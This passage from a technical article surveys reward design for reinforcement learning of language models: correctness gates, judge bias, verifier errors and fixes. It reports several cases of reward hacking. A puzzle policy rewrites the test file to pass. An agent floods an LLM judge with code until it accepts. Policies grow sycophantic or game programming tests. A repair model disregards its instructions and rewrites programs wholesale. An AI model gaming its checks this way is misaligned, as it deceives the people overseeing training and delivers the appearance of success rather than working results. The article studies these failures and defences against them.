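| Ordinary GRPO, verifier only | 24.8% |
| Product of the step scores as the reward, no gate | 10.0% |
| Product of the step scores, with the gate | 26.7% |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The gate made a large difference to both ways of using step scores. Without it, the process reward model replaced the verifier, so the comparison shows the harm of leaving out the verifier more than the merit of this particular gate. Agrawal and colleagues also tried adding the verifier's result to every step's score on all prompts. Giving that result more weight did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

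VeriGate's lead over ordinary GRPO is smaller and less consistent across tests. About two-thirds of it came from one test, AMC, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes a length bias from GRPO, averaged 26.6% without step scores. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, VeriGate raised the average from 42.0% to 43.6%, and the ungated product lowered it only to 40.9%. Those runs used LoRA, which also limited padding in the earlier medical experiment.

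To look for exploitation, Agrawal and colleagues scored the policies' responses with a second process reward model that had played no part in training:

| Method | Training judge | Second judge | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the step scores, no gate | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.017 |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.016 |

Both policies were almost always wrong on these problems, but the ungated one had learned to write answers that scored well only with its own judge. Its high-scoring wrong answers were longer and had more steps than its low-scoring wrong answers.

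Scoring wrong answers helped in HERO and VeriGate, but H2R's results suggest that it is harmful. The difference may be due to the kind of score. HERO's reward model was trained on problems with checkable answers, and in a typical group containing both right and wrong answers, it ranked the right ones higher about nine times out of ten. Its ranking of wrong answers may therefore reflect how close each was to being right. H2R's process score rewards reasoning that looks sound, which a policy can imitate without getting closer to a proof. The main HERO and VeriGate runs also used larger groups, with eight responses each, so more groups contained a right answer for the verifier to reward. No experiment has varied the kind of score and the group size separately.

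### No reward for damage

An agent that acts on files and records can give a good answer and still damage something, so judging the answer alone is not enough. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Change*, studied a tutoring agent that keeps a student's course files, exercises and learning record. In one case, a student asked for an explanation of conditional probability. The agent wrote an accurate handout, then logged a learning event that updated the student's profile, although the student had submitted no work. The untrained model, Qwen3.8-27B, passed an LLM judge's assessment of content in 169 of 180 trials, but failed the checks on records and procedure in 77 of those 169.

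Their system saves a copy of the workspace before and after every tool call. A verifier compares these copies with a private list of what the task allows, so it catches a forbidden change even if the agent later reverses it. The reward is:

reward = (1 − C) · (0.35T + 0.35P + 0.30J)

C is 1 if the agent makes any forbidden change, such as editing a protected file or recording an attempt twice. T is the share of required operations the agent completed, and P is the share of ordering rules it followed, such as reading a document before revising it. J is an LLM judge's rating of the teaching, based on the saved files and tool results rather than what the agent claims to have done.

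Suppose two responses complete every operation in the right order. One contains an excellent lesson, with J = 1, but also makes an unauthorised change to the student's profile. The other contains an ordinary lesson, with J = 0.6, and makes no such change. The gate cuts the first response's reward from 1.00 to 0 and leaves the second's at 0.88. It also saves money, because the system doesn't call the judge for the first response. Incomplete responses that do no damage can still earn partial credit, so the policy can learn from them.

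Wang and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on 1,000 tasks for 250 updates, then ran three trials on each of 60 new tasks:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Complete success, weighted by type of task | 51.47% | 80.74% |
| Passed the judge's content assessment | 93.9% | 93.9% |
| Trials with a forbidden side effect | 84 of 180 | 18 of 180 |
| Trials that failed a required check on the records | 63 of 180 | 1 of 180 |

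Almost all of the improvement came from handling the workspace correctly, which the content judge could not have rewarded. But T and P also reward careful behaviour, and Wang and colleagues did not train a version without the gate, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain depends on setting the reward to zero.

The policy mostly learned to avoid making changes. On tasks that called for an explanation and no change to the student's record, success rose from 13 of 30 trials to 30 of 30. On diagnostic tasks, where the agent had to read the student's history and make a justified change, success stayed at 12 of 30. It fell from six of six trials to four of six on simple profile updates, and by the same amount on scheduling. Wang and colleagues note that GRPO gives every action in an episode the same advantage, which makes it easier to learn to avoid changes than to learn which changes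 are justified.

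## What bias gets past the gate?

A gate stops a fluent wrong answer from outranking a right one, but the judge can still prefer one right answer to another for a bad reason. The gate also protects the policy only as far as its check is accurate and complete.

### When every answer is right

Suppose four responses to a prompt all pass the verifier, and the judge scores them 0.80, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.81. The extra 0.01 might come from a bold heading. The mean is 0.805 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so GRPO's advantages are −1, +1, −1 and +1. Two wrong and two right answers would get the same advantages from the verifier alone, so training pushes the policy towards the heading as hard as it would towards a right answer.

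Groups in which every response is right become more common as the policy improves. If each response has a 50% chance of being right, all eight responses in a group are right only 0.4% of the time. At 90%, all eight are right 43% of the time.

HERO's score bands don't solve the problem. They stretch the correct answers' scores to fill the range from 0.95 to 1.05, so a gap of 0.01 and a gap of 0.0001 both become 0.10. If training then divides by the standard deviation, each of the four advantages is again −1 or +1. HERO's prompt weighting can shrink these updates but never removes them.

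A bad ranking of right answers can also make a policy less accurate. In *HaPRL*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about large images by zooming in on parts of them. Wrong answers earned nothing, and right answers earned a score for the quality of the search, which a judge assigned by comparing it with a record of how a person had searched the same image. With this reward, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 44.3% on six tests, compared with 34.0% when every right answer earned the same. But when the researchers shuffled the records, so that the judge compared each search with one from a different image, accuracy fell to 28.6%, below the 31.4% the model scored before reinforcement learning, even though wrong answers still earned nothing.

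*CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect can be when a training method standardises each part of the reward separately and then adds the parts. If eight responses are all right and one scores 0.01 lower than the others on a secondary reward, that response's total is −2.47. In a group with four right and four wrong answers, each wrong answer's total is −1.87. Training therefore discourages the right answer in the first group more strongly than the wrong answers in the second.

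The secondary reward in the maths runs was for brevity, so no judge was involved, but the reward arithmetic is the same. Removing the secondary rewards raised maths accuracy by more than seven points on each of three models. It also lowered writing scores by more than four points, so removing them everywhere was not a good solution.

### Making small differences count for less

The table compares several ways of handling the four right answers. It shows the gap in advantage between judge scores of 0.80 and 0.81, and between right and wrong answers in an evenly split group.

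| Method | Gap between 0.80 and 0.81 | Gap between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hard gate, divided by the standard deviation | 2 | 2 |
| HERO's bands, divided | 2 | 2 |
| HERO's bands, not divided | 0.1 | 1 |
| Hard gate, not divided | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Verifier's advantage, plus 0.1 × judge's score if right | 0.001 | 2.1 |
| Judge ignored among right answers | 0 | 2 |

**Dropping the division** by the standard deviation keeps small differences small. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this with a reward model and no gate. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the score on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts from 61.1 to 68.1. According to the paper, when responses are almost equally good, most of the standard deviation is noise, and dividing by it turns that noise into full-sized advantages. The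 division enlarges a bias in the same way. With maths rewards of 0 or 1, dropping the division made little difference.

It was not enough in Leng and colleagues' experiments, where maths accuracy stayed more than six points below that of the runs without secondary rewards. The brevity reward ranged from 0 to 1, so two right answers could receive very different rewards before any division. Halving the weight of the secondary rewards recovered much less accuracy than removing them.

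A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) considers this for a model that recommends products, with rewards based on how many of up to 40 people named an item. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can give a match with one person's choice the same advantage as a match with everyone's. It still helped a 2-billion-parameter model in the paper's tests, so the worst case isn't typical.

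**Capping the judge's share** means adding its score to the advantages after GRPO has computed them from the verifier alone. *ExTra* (2026) does this with a bonus for novel answers, which only correct answers can earn. When every answer in a group is correct, the verifier's advantages are zero and only the small bonus remains. The same design would work with a judge's score, as in the fifth row of the table, but *ExTra* didn't test that.

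**Tying the scores** of right answers stops the judge from favouring one right answer over another. For each group of responses, Leng and colleagues replace the secondary scores with the closest set in which a response with a higher main reward never gets a lower secondary score, and all responses with the maximum main reward get the same one. On the three models, maths accuracy rose from 41.3% to 48.8%, 46.6% to 56.4% and 50.2% to 56.5%.

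With a pass-or-fail verifier, this also discards the judge's justified preferences among right answers, and those preferences may be why the developer added a judge. An adaptive version keeps the ranking if the secondary score has usually agreed with the main reward among passing responses. But it can measure agreement only when the main reward varies among those responses, and a pass-or-fail verifier gives them all the same score.

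Small differences in score are sometimes worth enlarging. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a text-similarity score that exceeds 0.9 whether a response has one mistake or ten. The paper's method stretches such scores within a group. This makes sense for a rule that counts mistakes, but it is harder to justify for a judge whose score for the same text varies by 0.02 between readings. Even a repeatable difference could be a bias.

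### When the check is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the verifier knows which answers are right. Tao and colleagues tested several checks on 750 responses to 250 mathematics problems:

| Check | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, math_reward | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Rule-based, math_verify (verl version) | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Rule-based, Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 1.6% |
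| Model trained to match answers | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| Reward model, score of at least 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, score of at least 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% |

Half of the problems had answers in forms that rule-based checks tend to get wrong, so these figures are worse than a developer should expect on ordinary problems. The strictest check failed on details such as punctuation or a missing box around the answer. Others rejected a set of solutions listed in a different order.

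A wrongly rejected answer wastes a sample and can also steer the policy away from correct solutions. Suppose all four responses in a group are right but the check accepts only one. GRPO gives that one an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58, so training discourages three correct solutions. If the accepted response differs only in its formatting, the policy learns the formatting, which is fairly harmless, but if it differs in its method, the policy may learn to avoid a method that works. Score bands can't fix this, because even the highest-rated rejected answer receives far less reward than any accepted one.

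Training on problems labelled hard to verify had mixed effects in HERO's experiments. With the verifier alone, accuracy rose from 69.1% to 76.2% on MATH500 but fell from 39.1% to 28.7% on Minerva, another set of problems with easily checked answers. False rejections may not explain all of the drop, because the researchers labelled a problem hard to verify if the verifier rejected a sampled solution, and some of those solutions were presumably wrong.

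The opposite error is a check that accepts wrong answers. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks. One was rewarded for passing the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about a hundred per task. With the original tests, 2,821 rewarded programs failed the larger set. An audit found that 48% of these were actually wrong; in the rest, the larger set was at fault or the case was unclear. Yet after 400 steps the two versions differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks.

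This is surprising, since the weak tests accepted the same wrong programs every time, so the errors couldn't average out. The likely reason is that the gaps in the tests differed from task to task. Finding a wrong program that passes three tests about sorting doesn't help a model pass three tests about dates, much as the policies in Yue and Vance's experiments could not generalise from errors without a pattern. The wrong programs also appeared before training and did not become more common during it. The experiment was short and the models were small, so it doesn't show that weak tests are safe in longer runs. Zhang found where the tests were weak, using little compute, by sampling 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counting those that passed the weak tests but failed the larger set. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with where the wrongly rewarded programs later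 appeared.

### A cheat that works on every task

A gap in the verifier that all tasks share is much more dangerous. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses arithmetic puzzles in which a model combines three or four numbers to reach a target. The model returns a program and a copy of the test file, and the verifier runs the program against that copy, so the model can pass any puzzle by rewriting the test. When the verifier was the only reward, a 3-billion-parameter policy cheated in more than 96% of its responses, whatever the strength of the KL penalty.

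The researchers added a discriminator, a model that learns during training to distinguish the policy's outputs from a set of demonstrations. The policy's reward is the verifier's result multiplied by the discriminator's estimated probability that the output is a demonstration. With this reward, cheating fell to 1% and the share of puzzles really solved rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating began to spread around step 30 but then disappeared.

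The policy's cheating becomes easier to recognise as the policy cheats more. In an idealised example, cheating is the only visible difference between outputs, and 10% of the demonstrations cheat, compared with 90% of the policy's passing outputs. The best possible discriminator then gives a cheating output a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), or 0.1, of being a demonstration, and an honest output a probability of 0.9.

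Damani and colleagues also compared multiplying the two scores with adding them. With the values above, the average rewards for two ways of behaving are:

| Behaviour | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Always cheats | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 |
| Honest, right 20% of the time | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 |

Multiplying the verifier's reward by the discriminator's score gives honest work a higher average reward than cheating, even while the policy usually fails. Adding the two scores leaves honest work and cheating tied, because a recognised cheat still gets the verifier's full point. In the experiment, the choice of formula mattered a great deal on the puzzles but had little effect when the policy fixed bugs in programs. The discriminator helped with bug fixing under either formula, because small edits looked more like human repairs.

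The discriminator depends on good demonstrations (about 10% of the puzzle demonstrations involved cheating) and can itself be biased. A discriminator that compared whole stories instead of short descriptions of them relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung up and down during training.

### When nothing passes

With a hard gate, the policy learns nothing from a group in which every attempt is wrong, however good the judge is. On a very hard task, nearly every group is like this. If 1% of attempts succeed, 92% of groups of eight contain no success.

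Verma, whose handbook *What Broke & Why* describes a series of training runs on one or a few GPUs, recommends starting with the plumbing when the reward is stuck at zero. The code that extracts the answer may be failing, or the reward for correct formatting may be misconfigured. If the rewards really are all zero, Verma's order of remedies is:

1. Fine-tune the model on worked examples until it sometimes succeeds.
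2. Give partial credit, for example for overlap between the answer and the reference.
3. Add a correctness gate once the policy starts to exploit a reward with several parts.

The gate therefore comes last, once enough attempts succeed for some to pass it. Partial credit from a rule also keeps the judge from affecting rewards in failing groups, unlike soft gates and score bands.

These steps may not be enough if the task is too hard for the model. Verma's 14-billion-parameter model trained stably on bugs in full software repositories but didn't learn to fix them. The handbook's remedy is on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own attempts and a stronger model supplies the training signal for each token. This gives feedback even on failed attempts, but only if the stronger model can do the task. Verma advises testing that first.

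Fine-tuning on examples can also lower accuracy. The models in Chen and colleagues' experiments could not reliably write the zoom command, so the researchers first trained them to imitate example searches. This lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 40.1% to 31.4%. A gentler version, with more of the original examples and two passes over them instead of five, left it at 39.8%. After reinforcement learning with the gated reward, the first version reached 44.3% and the gentler one 49.0%.

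### When the gate is a judge

Rules can't recognise every correct answer, so developers often use a language model to compare an answer with the reference. The judge's errors then affect the gate. In Lyu and colleagues' study, six answer-matching judges were 93–99% accurate on a balanced set of a policy's ordinary responses. But a policy also produces unusual responses during training, and judges of this kind can accept junk such as a lone bracket.

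*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes such a failure in a checker that combined rules with an LLM judge. During reinforcement learning, an agent began putting increasingly complex strings of code into its actions on search tasks. The code overwhelmed the judge, which accepted the actions as correct. Adding a check on the style of the output stopped this exploit.

Chen and colleagues used one frozen model, Qwen3-VL-30B, to decide whether an answer was right, to score the search behind it, and to grade the final tests. A wrong answer that passes the gate in training would also count as right in the results. The comparison with the outcome-only policy is still useful, because the same gate rewarded and graded both. The search score depended heavily on outside information. With the human records, the judge's ranking of right answers raised accuracy from 34.0% to 44.3%, but without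 them it reached only 36.4%. Using search paths written by another model, which had seen the correct answers, gave 39.9%.

A learned gate can also work without a reference answer. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a small network called the auditor to spot responses that exploit a reward model. It reads the reward model's internal numbers instead of its score. During the auditor's training, a second policy searched for responses that earned a high reward and got past the auditor. The researchers then froze the auditor and trained an ordinary policy with this reward:

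reward = R · A^γ

R is the reward model's score, A is the auditor's estimate that the response is genuine, and γ sets how severe the gate is. On a test of 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high scores, the reward model's average score was 0.91 for genuine responses and 0.89 for exploits, almost no difference. The auditor's averages were 0.89 and 0.21. With γ = 2, those averages would leave a genuine response with 79% of its reward and an exploit with 4%. Across three kinds of exploit, genuine responses actually kept 78–82% and exploits kept 5–7%.

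The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B behaved after training:

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | No gate | With the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Average length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 157 |
| Programs that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |

The auditor almost eliminated the increase in sycophancy and length, but the policy still gamed the programming tests nearly five times as often as before training. Retraining the reward model on the exploits the searching policy had found worked less well and left gaming at 32.3%.

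An auditor must also have been trained on the right kind of exploit. One trained on sycophancy could detect excessive length, but auditors trained on either of those were little better than guessing when it came to programs that gamed the tests (0.55–0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The auditor's training examples of genuine responses came from the preference data, filtered with task-specific measures of quality. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss failures that originate in that data. If people preferred confident answers and the filter didn't measure confidence, nothing in the auditor's training would mark overconfidence as an exploit.

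### When the check covers only part of the task

A check can be perfectly accurate and still leave out most of what matters. In a medical answer, a rule might confirm the dose but not the advice around it. Every response with the right dose then passes, and the judge's scores alone determine which advice training reinforces, so its biases about length, tone and formatting affect what the model learns. A narrower check passes more responses, which makes the reward depend more on the judge.

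In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), each answer consisted of several pairs, but the verifier checked only the last one. The prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the correct last pair. Copying the hint earned the same reward as solving the problem, so training on that reward could not favour the real solution.

The unchecked part of an output can also get worse when there is no judge. Damani and colleagues trained a model to repair programs, with unit tests as the only reward. It passed more tests but learned to rewrite the programs from scratch, although its instructions told it not to. Such rewrites are much less useful to a programmer who wants to review the repair. With the discriminator, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed about as small as the human ones.

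Chen and colleagues report a similar decline in the quality of their outcome-only policy's searches. On the hardest set of images, the policy's accuracy rose from 6.6% to 8.5%, while the judged quality of the searches behind its right answers fell from 71.5 to 65.6. The evidence is thin, because those accuracies correspond to 7 and 9 right answers out of 106. Across all six tests, search quality hardly changed.

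For writing, no rule checks the main result, so Leng and colleagues used a rubric judge as the gate. A reward model and a length reward supplied the secondary scores, which their method forced to follow the rubric judge's ranking. This removes some of the reward model's errors, but it also removes any disagreement that might have exposed the rubric judge's errors. On one of the three models, only one of seven other training methods scored higher than the default version when the rubric judge graded the responses, but five did when a judge from another model family graded the same responses.
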